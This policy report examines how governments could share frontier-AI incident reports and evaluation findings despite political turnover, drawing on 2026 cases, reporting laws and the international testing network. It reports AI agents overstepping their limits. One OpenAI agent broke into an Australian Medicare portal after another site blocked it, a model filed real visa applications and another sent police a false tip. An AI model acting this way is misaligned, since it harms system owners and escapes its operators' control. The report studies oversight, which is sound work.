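# Designing international sharing of AI incident and evaluation information that survives changes of government

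## What governments share about frontier AI, and how

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day. A few companies build them, most of them in the United States or China, but people use them nearly everywhere, so a model can do damage in a country that had no part in building or testing it. Since 2023 several governments have set up institutes to test these models, and since late 2024 the institutes have worked together in an international network. In 2026, after a series of cases in which AI systems broke into other people's computers, heads of government began to ask for closer cooperation, with a regular exchange of incident reports, test results and warnings about attackers.

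Designers of any such exchange have to plan for political turnover, meaning a change of government, or of a government's priorities, that alters how a state treats the arrangement. A new cabinet may lose interest in reporting, close the office that did it, or fall out with a partner whose secrets it already holds. Governments now share less with each other than the year's announcements suggest, which limits how much there is to protect.

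### The Medicare breach

An OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government website on 19 June 2026, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task of many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision. OpenAI was running this one internally, without the usual safeguards of its public models, and its task was to research medical spending. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then obtained both public and non-public data from the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal of Services Australia, the agency responsible for the country's public health insurance.

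These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), a timeline based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese gave the date as 18 June. It was still the 18th in California.

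OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a retrospective review of what the company described as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". It emailed Services Australia about a "security vulnerability" at 2.42am on 10 September, using an inbox where members of the public leave cybersecurity tips. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep, and the agency confirmed the flaw after the weekend, on Tuesday 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email arrived.

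The prime minister's office therefore learned of the breach roughly 92 days after it happened. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI had the incident on record, another 29 before it wrote to the agency, and nine more within the Australian government. Albanese said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*), and he described the incident in a speech at the United Nations. By then, the government was treating three more of its systems as potentially compromised (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI has since apologised. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company admitted it should have passed on preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its own investigation.

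The case is useful to a designer because it involved many people, hardly any two of whom needed the same information.

Services Australia's security team needed the technical details immediately. The agent had found a way to make the server carry out instructions through the public reporting page, without an account or password. The agency was able to confirm the flaw on 15 September, 88 days later, so it had probably been open to anyone else who found it during that time. The Institute of Health and Welfare needed a much shorter message on the same day as Services Australia, saying that an agent had tried to get into its systems and that it should check its logs. The AI Safety Institute could have waited a little longer, but it needed to know which model this was, what instructions it had, what safeguards OpenAI had left off and whether the same behaviour had turned up elsewhere. The prime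 minister's office needed a one-page explanation in plain English before the press had one. In the tabled messages, staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready.

Any other government with a public statistics portal had reason to learn that an agent on a harmless research task had been blocked by one site and had then broken into the next. Governments such as Canada's and Singapore's did not need the list of files on an Australian server or the exact method of entry to be warned, and circulating the method would have been dangerous while the flaw was open. The US government had a use for the full account because it is the government best placed to press OpenAI, an American company.

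A round-the-clock contact office would have saved most of the nine days that the Australian government lost, but it would not have shortened the 83 days before the email. Shortening that period requires making companies look for such events sooner and report them before the analysis is complete. That depends on law or pressure in the company's home country, which for most of the world is a foreign country.

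### What counts as an incident

People in this field use the same few words in different senses, and the differences decide who hears about what.

"Frontier model" is the least troublesome term. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group of experts with a co-lead at Cambridge, defines frontier AI by capability and deliberately sets no threshold of size or computing power. Legislators want something they can measure, so they use the number of arithmetic operations that went into training a model. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" above 10^25 operations, and California's law starts at 10^26. A model trained with a number of operations between these thresholds can therefore count as a frontier model in the EU but not in California.

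"Incident" is harder to define, because some definitions are based on harm and others on an AI system's behaviour. The World Internet Conference counts an event as an AI incident if the development, use or failure of an AI system leads to consequences such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, infringement of rights or loss of property. In October 2026, the US standards institute (NIST), signals intelligence agency (NSA) and civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, which sets out ten voluntary practices for companies that train and test advanced agents. *Key Practices* defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent does something significant that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to do, and in doing so undermines the rules and safeguards meant to keep it to its task and under human oversight. This definition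 applies even if nobody outside the company is harmed.

A strict harm test captures little of the Medicare breach beyond the intrusion itself, because OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records, personal information or credentials. Under a behaviour test, the breach looks like a clear incident. The behaviour test matters more for an international exchange, because an agent that breaks into a statistics portal may later break into a system where it can do more harm. To cover both tests, an AI incident can be defined as an event in which an AI system caused harm or acted seriously outside its authorisation.

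A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. The agent's failed attempt on the Institute of Health and Welfare is one in the ordinary sense. NIST, NSA and CISA define the term slightly more narrowly, as an occurrence that fell short of a control incident but presented "a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. Under their definitions, a sufficiently determined failed attempt might count as a full incident. Near misses are more common and less embarrassing than incidents, which ought to make them easier to share, but few rules require anyone to share them.

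An evaluation finding is the result of testing a model's capabilities, behaviour or safeguards, and it needs to be separated from the test materials. For example, "This model can find and exploit a certain class of software flaw without human help" is a finding, and an ally can act on it by patching those flaws. The test materials are the tasks, working attack code and scoring keys behind the finding. If they leak, developers can train their models to pass the test, which makes it unreliable for everyone, and attackers may be able to use the code.

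Threat intelligence, finally, is information about the people who attack or misuse AI systems and the methods they use. The US agencies also distinguish outsiders' actions from a model's own behaviour. When an agent follows instructions that an outsider has planted (a "prompt injection"), they do not treat the agent's action as the primary cause of a control incident. Two break-ins can therefore look identical to the victim but belong in different channels, one for people who study model behaviour and the other for people who track criminals and foreign intelligence services. On the first day, the victim often cannot tell which channel is the right one.

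### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that officials tend to treat as one.

Information sharing is continuous and runs in all directions. Participants pass on findings, threat intelligence and lessons before anything has gone wrong, usually by choice, and they stop as soon as they fear that being open will lead to a fine, a lawsuit or an advantage for a competitor. In incident reporting, a defined event triggers a one-way report, usually from a company to an authority and usually required by a law or order. In incident response, the developer's own teams and whoever else has to help contain the damage and recover from it in real time.

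OpenAI's email to Services Australia was a voluntary report, and the agency's overnight work on the server was response. A notice to other countries about how the agent had behaved would have been information sharing, which is what an exchange between governments would mostly involve. The distinction also explains part of the delay, because OpenAI held back its report until it had finished investigating. The Forum warns about deadlines that require a completed analysis of causes, since they lead to either unreliable reports or unreasonable burdens. Its warning implies that a short first notice should come before the analysis, which is roughly what OpenAI later said it should have done.

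The Forum argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better than mandatory reports, because broad reporting triggers make serious cases hard to find among trivial ones and discourage companies from speaking freely. The argument has some merit, since a regulator who receives thousands of reports of agents attempting blocked actions will not read them all. But the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, and a voluntary channel lets them decide which near misses to disclose. The record of 2026 gives some reason to doubt that a voluntary channel is enough.

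### Where the information comes from

Almost everything governments know about incidents with frontier models originates inside companies. In October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that a model asked to fill in a practice copy of a US government form during testing had found the real form on a live State Department website when the practice copy failed to load. The model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes this incident and another from the same disclosure, in which a model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected the tip in late September and told the police in early October.

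In the Philadelphia case, nearly all the delay came before Anthropic knew about the incident, and it then told the police within weeks at most. In the Australian Medicare breach, both detection and notification were slow. Most legal deadlines start at discovery, so they address only slow notification, and they may even make a company less eager to search its old logs.

Companies decide how, when and what to report about AI incidents, and they decide differently each time. Some disclosures result more from journalists' inquiries than from any procedure. Google's Gemini hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test run, and Fischer and Presta report that Google told the public nearly two months later, after the *Wall Street Journal* had asked for comment. They contrast this with OpenAI, which allowed a public report and an outside investigation after its agents broke into the software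 platform Hugging Face.

Government evaluators are the next source. The UK AI Security Institute, the Canadian AI Safety Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) test models or develop methods for testing them. Their findings concern what a model could do, so they are the only source that can warn of trouble before it happens. The evaluators depend on access that companies grant, often under confidentiality terms, so an institute may hold a finding it is not free to share with a foreign counterpart.

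Most arrangements neglect users as a source of information. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, told other leaders in October that what the world knows about the safety of frontier models comes from their developers, while governments and businesses that use the models run into serious failures of their own. Few of these users have anywhere to send a report. The World Internet Conference assessed the readiness of 24 countries using public information up to the end of August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 per cent, or at most seven, had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The group cautions that its sample cannot be used to rank countries or draw conclusions about others. Still, the finding suggests that most potential members of an exchange would have little information of their own to contribute.

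### What the law obliges companies to report

The remaining source is mandatory reporting. The EU and a few US states legally require developers of frontier models to report certain incidents, but no US federal law clearly does. The table shows the rules as of December 2026. The EU's code of practice has its own row because it gives the companies that have signed it deadlines that the AI Act lacks.

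| Law | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | A "serious incident" with a general-purpose model of systemic risk: death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | "Without undue delay" | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
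| EU code of practice (voluntary) | As above, with serious cybersecurity breaches as an express category | First report within 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | As above |
| California, SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": chiefly death or injury from stolen model weights or from loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that materially raises such a risk | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours where there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in 24-hour cases, a competent authority such as the police |
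| New York, RAISE Act (takes effect at the start of 2027) | Essentially California's definition | 72 hours | New York State, through an office in its Department of Financial Services |

Illinois has passed a law, SB 315, that also takes effect at the start of 2027, with the same 72 hours and essentially the same definition.

The reporting deadlines look strict, but most events don't meet the definitions that trigger them. Fischer and Presta conclude that no case so far of an AI agent breaking out has clearly met the American definition. Their examples are much like the Medicare breach. An agent gets in somewhere it should not be, nobody dies, and usually nobody's personal data leaks. The European position is less clear. The Act's list of harms arguably leaves out this sort of intrusion, although non-binding guidance from the European Commission says that serious incidents include cybersecurity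 breaches. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face breach to the AI Office, which found the report insufficient and opened an investigation, but it remains unclear whether the company had to report at all.

Now suppose that a future breach of an Australian system does meet one of these definitions. The developer would report it to authorities in Brussels, Sacramento or Albany, but none of the laws requires it to notify the government of the country where the harm occurred. The laws also differ on whether the recipient may pass the report to a foreign government. The AI Act allows the Commission and the EU's member states to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators once they have concluded a confidentiality arrangement with them. California's statute lets the state send reports to the federal government, the state legislature and other state agencies, but has no matching provision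 for foreign governments. The reporting duties therefore inform a few authorities but don't by themselves get the information to other countries.

### Channels in operation

The oldest multilateral channel is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science ("the Network"). It began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and took its present name in December 2025. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States; China is not a member.

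The Network is operating, and its members mostly share testing methods. They have tested the same models side by side, in several languages and later with agents, to find out why two laboratories get different results from what is meant to be the same test. The reasons are mundane, such as one team giving the model more attempts, translating the questions slightly differently, or using software to score answers that a person would have scored more strictly. Until institutes settle these differences, one country's evaluation findings are hard for another to use, because nobody can tell whether a model that scores 60 per cent in London would score the same in Tokyo. This groundwork is valuable, and its low sensitivity is a good part of the reason ten governments with rather different foreign policies can do it together. The Network does not require its members to report incidents to each other.

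Governments share more sensitive material in smaller groups. On 13 October 2026 the United Kingdom and Canada renewed a partnership between their AI institutes that dates from May 2024. According to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), the two governments will work together on interoperable AI security standards and identify priorities for later cooperation on common international standards. They will improve their information-sharing arrangements, "including through appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting". They will also hold regular exchanges on frontier capabilities, emerging risks and evaluation methods, and will explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

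The Five Eyes are the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. Their channels existed long before frontier AI. The announcement's reference to them matters because the United Kingdom and Canada can share sensitive AI reports through a system that already has secure lines, cleared staff and settled habits about who may see what. The channel is operating in the sense that this infrastructure exists, but outsiders cannot tell how much information about AI passes through it. In June 2026, the five governments jointly and publicly called on organisations to act on fast-changing cyber risks from AI.

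The cooperation between the institutes has outlasted Rishi Sunak and Justin Trudeau, the prime ministers in office when it began. In the renewal, the two sides agreed only to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations. The announcement sets no trigger or deadline for reports, so each government can decide what to tell the other.

Australia belongs to the Network and the Five Eyes and has an AI Safety Institute, but none of these helped it learn of the Medicare breach sooner. Governments can share with each other only what they know, and until September a company, not a government, had the information.

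### Channels that exist on paper

The autumn of 2026 produced several proposals to do better, and it is easy to mistake them for arrangements already at work.

The proposal with the broadest support is the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), launched at the UN General Assembly on 21 September. Leaders and ministers of 20 countries signed it that day, along with the president of the European Commission. The signatories ask companies to accept mandatory pre-deployment testing and independent evaluation. They ask governments to coordinate standards and become more transparent, including through "shared reporting of serious safety incidents". They also ask UN members to explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

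The Call for Control is a political declaration that creates no office, form or duty, so nobody can report an incident through it. Its signatories are much more varied than the Network's members, ranging from Norway and Germany to Kazakhstan, Bahrain and South Africa. Five of the Network's ten members had signed at the launch: Australia, Canada, the EU (through the Commission), Kenya and Singapore. The other five members, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and South Korea, had not, and neither had China. So the states that most want shared reporting mostly have no frontier developers of their own, and would receive far more information than they could give.

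Singapore has described in the most detail what shared reporting might look like. On 28 October, at a virtual leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland, Prime Minister Wong proposed a voluntary pilot. Interested countries would first agree on a common set of incident categories and on what details to record. They would then look for secure ways to collect and exchange reports, see what worked, and only then consider a wider framework. Wong's model is aviation, where investigators study close calls as well as crashes. The pilot would likewise cover what he called "serious failures or near misses" that users encounter and that no existing rule requires anyone to report, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026).

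This is a modest and sensible first step. User reports would give governments a source of information that does not depend on developers' willingness to talk, and the work on categories would be useful even if the exchange itself failed. The comparison with aviation may be limited, though. A pilot who reports a near miss usually knows what happened in the cockpit, but a hospital or tax office whose AI agent has done something strange sees the outcome and perhaps a log, while the developer holds most of the information that would explain it. User reports can show that something is going wrong in many places at once, but finding out why will often require information from the developer.

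As of December 2026, the pilot is only a proposal. EconoTimes' *Wong Proposes Voluntary Pilot to Share Cross-Border AI Incident Reports* (2026) notes that Finland and Norway promised expert-level talks among interested countries, but gave no timetable and did not say in their joint statement that anyone had accepted the pilot. Other ideas are also untested, including a proposal that the United States and China notify each other of AI incidents.

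Governments have also asked companies directly for information, a step that takes little effort and binds no one. *Countries urge AI giants to report cyber incidents faster* (Ng, 2026) describes a closed-door meeting during Singapore's cybersecurity week in October, where several countries pressed Anthropic and OpenAI for greater transparency and faster reporting when AI systems carry out attacks.

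### The American disclosure process

The US government, which has the most leverage over frontier developers, has started to build its own reporting system. On 29 September 2026 the White House published an executive order on "super intelligence", its term for advanced AI, together with an industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes an administration that prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the accord, which commits them to several layers of controls and audits. President Trump has called it "morally binding", which implies that it is not legally binding.

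A task force called the Super Intelligence Force is to turn this into policy. Its leaders reacted to Anthropic's visa applications by telling developers that they must disclose incidents immediately. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that they also warned all companies that they would not tolerate late notice, weak remedies or "a failure to take responsibility". The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gives it until about mid-February 2027 to decide how the government should handle the technology. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, is to design the process for companies to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards) and other trouble.

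At present, then, there is a demand and a plan. Stan notes, citing a White House account, that the first meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules. The voluntary practices that NIST, NSA and CISA published the next day do include notifying the government among their ten steps. Hoefer reads them as opening channels to the three agencies for reporting both incidents and near misses. Companies therefore have somewhere to report. If they choose not to, they face the displeasure of the White House, which may be a stronger incentive than a state-law penalty, at least while this White House cares about the subject. In November, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) named the sharing of incident information as one of the areas that need further work.

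For other governments, the most important question is what the US government will do with the reports. The demand concerns what companies tell the US government and gives allies no right to any of that information. If a US company's AI agent entered another country's systems, that country would still depend on the company or the US government choosing to tell it. If Michael's system works, the United States will hold the most complete collection of frontier incident reports in the world, and any international exchange without those reports will be much less informative.

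It will also hold them close to the president. A director of national intelligence and a Pentagon under secretary serve at the president's pleasure, and no statute would preserve the task force if the president changed course. Technical work has also been moving closer to the president. American evaluators would deal with their counterparts abroad through CAISSI, which is formally an independent division of the Commerce Department. In November PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026) carried an Associated Press report that the White House had recently asked CAISSI officials to report informally to one of its own offices, which raised concerns about the centre's independence.

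## What a change of government can do to sharing

The US centre has also lost much of its leadership. One director lasted only days in April 2026. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Stanciuc's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (2026). The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, is now acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three senior officials would leave the centre for the White House. The centre has stopped publishing its research, and Congress began asking why in August, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), carried by ABC News.

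A partner in Ottawa or Tokyo could explain this in several ways. The centre may have too few people left to write anything up, or someone in the White House may have told it to keep quiet. Or the administration may want foreign governments' findings for its own purposes, in which case the partner should be careful about what it sends. For the first few months, these situations would look much the same from outside.

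### How turnover damages an exchange

The table lists seven kinds of damage, roughly from the most visible to the least.

| Damage | What a partner would see first | Example from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Formal withdrawal | A speech, then a letter with a date on it | None from the Network, which still has all ten founding members |
| Change of mission | A new name, and topics the other side no longer wants to discuss | The UK and US institutes in 2025 |
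| Use of access as a bargaining tool | Something that usually arrives stops arriving, and a demand about another matter follows | Possibly the US request of September 2026, described below |
| Loss of staff or money | Slow replies, unfamiliar names, an empty seat at technical meetings | The US centre in 2026 |
| Political use of what others sent | One of its own findings in a foreign minister's speech | None known |
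| Silence about embarrassing events | A newspaper reveals an event that the other government knew about and did not report | Unclear; the US centre's unpublished research may be one |
| Disclosure to a third state or a favoured company | Usually nothing, until the third party acts on the information | None known |

When a state withdraws, as the United States did from the WHO, the remaining members can see what has ended and when. Everything else in the table can happen while a state stays a member, attends meetings and receives what the others send, so it can be harder to notice.

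Sharing can stop for lack of staff or money, without any minister deciding to end it. The US centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, so a handful of departures could end its part in an exchange. Funding cuts have similarly weakened bodies that share cyber threat information.

Silence is harder to recognise, because a partner that receives no reports cannot tell whether there was nothing to report or the reports were suppressed. A softened finding is worse than silence, because an ally that receives one may skip tests it would otherwise know it had to run. Critics quoted by the Associated Press worry that officials could alter or mute the US centre's findings to suit the technology industry.

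A new government could use shared findings for political purposes. Suppose Singapore tells Washington that an American company's new model gives out customers' bank details when someone asks in Malay. Singapore means the finding for the engineers who can fix the problem, but a White House quarreling with the company could read it out at a press conference instead. The company would then have good reason to stop giving Singapore early access, and Singapore would have good reason to send its next finding later, or not at all.

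The same finding would be worth money to the company's competitors and even more to a state looking for vulnerabilities to exploit. Governments already favour some companies over others in this market. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* that in July 2026 the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This concerned access to models and is not evidence of a leak, but a government used to making such decisions could easily start deciding which companies see other countries' test results.

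### Less able, less willing or hostile

The right response depends on why a partner has changed. A partner that still wants to share but has become less able to will answer when it can, fall behind on all topics equally and accept help. It needs help such as a shorter reporting form, borrowed staff or a second contact in case the first resigns. Stricter deadlines would achieve little, because it would miss those too.

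A less willing partner has the staff to share information but withholds some of it, so its gaps follow a pattern. It might report routine failures on time but withhold reports of incidents involving a company its government is courting. Money will not fix this, but the other members can offer the partner something it wants in return, stick to the topics it still cares about, or get the same information elsewhere, such as from the developers.

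A hostile partner uses what it receives against the state that sent it. It has good reason to attend meetings, reply promptly and ask good questions, so active participation doesn't show that it can be trusted. The other members have to stop sending it sensitive material and worry about what it already holds. Intelligence allies have at times withheld material from partners they no longer trusted.

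Confusing an understaffed office with a hostile one is harmful either way. The other participants may also lose an understaffed office's goodwill if they cut it off, and they may lend an expert to a hostile office if they think it is only overworked.

The US centre's recent record fits the first two explanations. Its small budget and empty posts suggest a lack of capacity. But it also went quiet in a year when the White House was taking closer control of it. Reuters reports that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to help manage the centre around April. Some people quoted by the Associated Press think this closeness could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. That would make it more able to share information, but possibly less free to do so. Nothing public suggests that it has misused an ally's findings.

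### What the new names changed

Britain's Conservative government founded the AI Safety Institute in 2023. Labour kept it after winning the July 2024 election, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, the human rights lawyer Mando Rachovitsa argues that Britain made the change to align itself with the priorities of the new US administration. She points out that both governments refused to sign the statement of that year's AI summit in Paris. If she is right, the US election changed the policy of another member state.

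When Britain renamed its institute, it also narrowed the institute's list of topics. The technology secretary at the time questioned whether staff should study bias, discrimination and freedom of expression, and the institute's public materials replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". The institute kept testing frontier models, so a foreign partner that relied on its findings about cyberattacks would have noticed little difference, but one interested in discrimination would have needed another source.

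US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. Its new task was to write guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards. Rachovitsa reports that NIST also told scientists working with the institute to remove "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of them.

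Companies had already recognised the institute's legal weakness. On 21 October 2024, two weeks before the presidential election, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and others sent a letter asking Congress to authorise the institute in law before the end of the year, according to *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Congress did not, and Lutnick could change the institute's job by announcing it.

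The second American renaming followed a September 2026 executive order that required every department to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) reports that some agencies still use "AI", so the new name is a weaker sign of a changed mission than the previous one was. Foreign partners have more reason to watch where the centre's staff now report than what the centre is called.

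The Network changed its name between the two American name changes. The United States and the United Kingdom proposed dropping "safety" from the name, and according to Rachovitsa the proposal at first failed. By the time the members met in San Diego in December 2025, they had accepted it. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the new name and the United Kingdom's new role as the Network's coordinator.

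The change narrowed what members might expect from each other. Their founding statement, signed in Seoul in May 2024, had suggested they might coordinate research, share resources and "relevant information", and exchange evaluations or develop them together. After San Diego they concentrated on how to measure. They agreed, for example, that an evaluator should decide what a test is for before running it and should report how uncertain the result is. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a summary by the UK's AISI, lists "What information should be shared, and what should not?" as an unsettled question. Anyone setting up an incident exchange would have to answer it first.

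### Who took part in the joint tests

Attendance at the Network's three joint testing exercises is a better guide to cooperation than the names. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) reviewed the published reports on all three and recorded what each member institute did.

| Exercise | What the institutes tested | Leads | US role |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 (pilot) | One model, Llama 3.1 405B, on three benchmarks | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Joint lead; ran a test in 14 languages |
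| February 2025 | Safeguards in ten languages, and cybersecurity | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Some input on the cybersecurity analysis, on weak evidence |
| July 2025 | Agents: leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity | Singapore, United Kingdom | None |

Accounts differ on whether the United States took part in the February exercise. Rachovitsa counts it as absent, and neither the title page of the multilingual report, *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), nor the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists it. Adan and colleagues found a trace of American input on the cybersecurity side, but no American among the credited authors. At best, then, the US institute went from running tests to commenting on others' tests in about three months.

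The dates only partly support blaming the new administration for this. President Trump took office on 20 January 2025, so preparations for a February exercise must have begun under President Biden, and the division of work may have been settled then too. The absence of the United States in July is better evidence, because it came a month after Lutnick gave the institute its new mission. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), the report on the July exercise, names the other nine members but not the United States. Nobody has publicly explained the absence, so it could reflect a shortage of staff as easily as a decision. Either way, it shows that a membership list is a poor guide to what each member contributes.

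The exercise went ahead without the Americans, and none of it depended on American computers or staff. Singapore ran the main tests on leaks and fraud on its own platform, and the United Kingdom ran the main cybersecurity tests. France and South Korea tried variations, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran their own cybersecurity tests, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks about phishing, impersonation and other fraud.

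A British or Singaporean departure would probably have done more harm. Adan and colleagues found that in all three exercises the leading institutes also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The reports record no model runs by Kenya or Canada in any of the exercises, although they may just describe the leads' work more fully. If a lead lost interest after an election, members that don't run models themselves would keep their expertise and their tasks but might have nowhere to run those tasks. The damage from a change of government therefore depends a good deal on whether other members rely on that country for equipment.

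The United States stayed in the Network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting and contributed to what the members agreed there. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) credits CAISI with founding the Network and describes American participation as a way to promote innovation, "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". At their July 2026 meeting in Seoul, the members completed their first guidance document for outside evaluators, which covers topics such as choosing benchmarks, drawing out a model's full ability and keeping logs. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) notes that the guidance builds on a NIST publication, so American technical work was still reaching the other nine members a year after the United States missed a joint test.

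The joint tests themselves may have stopped. Adan and colleagues looked for exercises published up to October 2026 and found none after July 2025. The new focus might be the reason, or the institutes might be slow to publish.

### The September request

In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give unreleased models to the UK AI Security Institute. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026) quotes a blunter reason for letting the US government go first, "because they're American companies". The companies did not object, and Anthropic restricted the institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according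 to Kommersant's *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026), which cites Politico.

The White House reversed itself within about two and a half weeks. On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that developers could again give the British early access, and The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026) interpreted this as a softer American stance on international safety work. Two and a half weeks can still be too long, because testing an unreleased model is meant to find problems before the public can use it, and a company with a launch date may not wait.

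The request about models may have been a bargaining move, as the two governments certainly had things to bargain over. Their Tech Prosperity Deal, an informal memorandum that includes joint AI research and work on common AI standards, has been stuck in disputes over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, as Kirkwood (2026) describes in *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions*. The United States has also threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce such taxes. But no published account ties the request to the tax, and the stated security reason is plausible on its own. The deal is the clearer warning, because a tax dispute has held up AI research that has no connection with tax.

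Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, notes that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to the institute, so the company may have started withholding models by its own choice before the White House stepped in. British access depended on the goodwill of two American companies, and the request was enough to outweigh it.

Relations between the two countries worsened only in some areas. In the same week, Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) reported a new partnership on AI and autonomous systems between the British defence ministry and the Pentagon. A partner judging American intentions by defence ties alone would have concluded that cooperation was growing, although model access suggested the opposite.

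### Fragile, or durable because it was narrow

Rachovitsa sees the record up to 2025 as a warning. She argues that Britain did more than any other country to build international cooperation on AI safety, then helped dismantle it, including its vocabulary. She expects a serious gap in both policy and scientific assessment. In 2026 the US centre went quiet and a single request interrupted British testing, which strengthens her case.

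The more hopeful reading is that technical staff carried on when governments changed. She herself quotes the head of South Korea's institute as saying, "We are doing science – and safety risks don't suddenly disappear." All ten members stayed, nine of them completed the July 2025 exercise, and the guidance document appeared on schedule. On this view, the work survived because it was narrow and kept out of politics. Seah and colleagues write that test results and model capabilities were not their main concern, and they identify the tested models only by letter, so ministers probably had little to object to.

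The evidence better supports calling the Network narrow than calling it unpolitical. NIST openly justifies American membership as a way to advance US interests, and the Network kept the United States, its largest member, partly by dropping a word it disliked. Those seem like reasonable compromises for a forum on measurement. An incident exchange could not make them so easily, because it would have to carry reports that embarrass somebody.

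The Network's survival is therefore weak evidence that such an exchange would survive. Its members are not obliged to send each other incident reports, so no government has had to decide whether to suppress one. The record does support the narrower conclusion that common methods and definitions can outlast a change of government even when the cooperation built on them does not. This is a reason to keep work on testing methods separate from the exchange of reports, so that a dispute over a sensitive report does not also end that work.

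### When turnover helps

New leaders can also want more cooperation than the old ones did. Andy Burnham and Mark Carney, for example, have deepened the British-Canadian partnership that began under earlier prime ministers. The Cabinet Office adds that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, gathered like-minded ministers on 18 September 2026 to strengthen international work on AI safety, and that Burnham has promised to make AI central to Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. As well as limiting the harm from a bad government, an exchange needs to let newly keen members take on more duties while their enthusiasm lasts.

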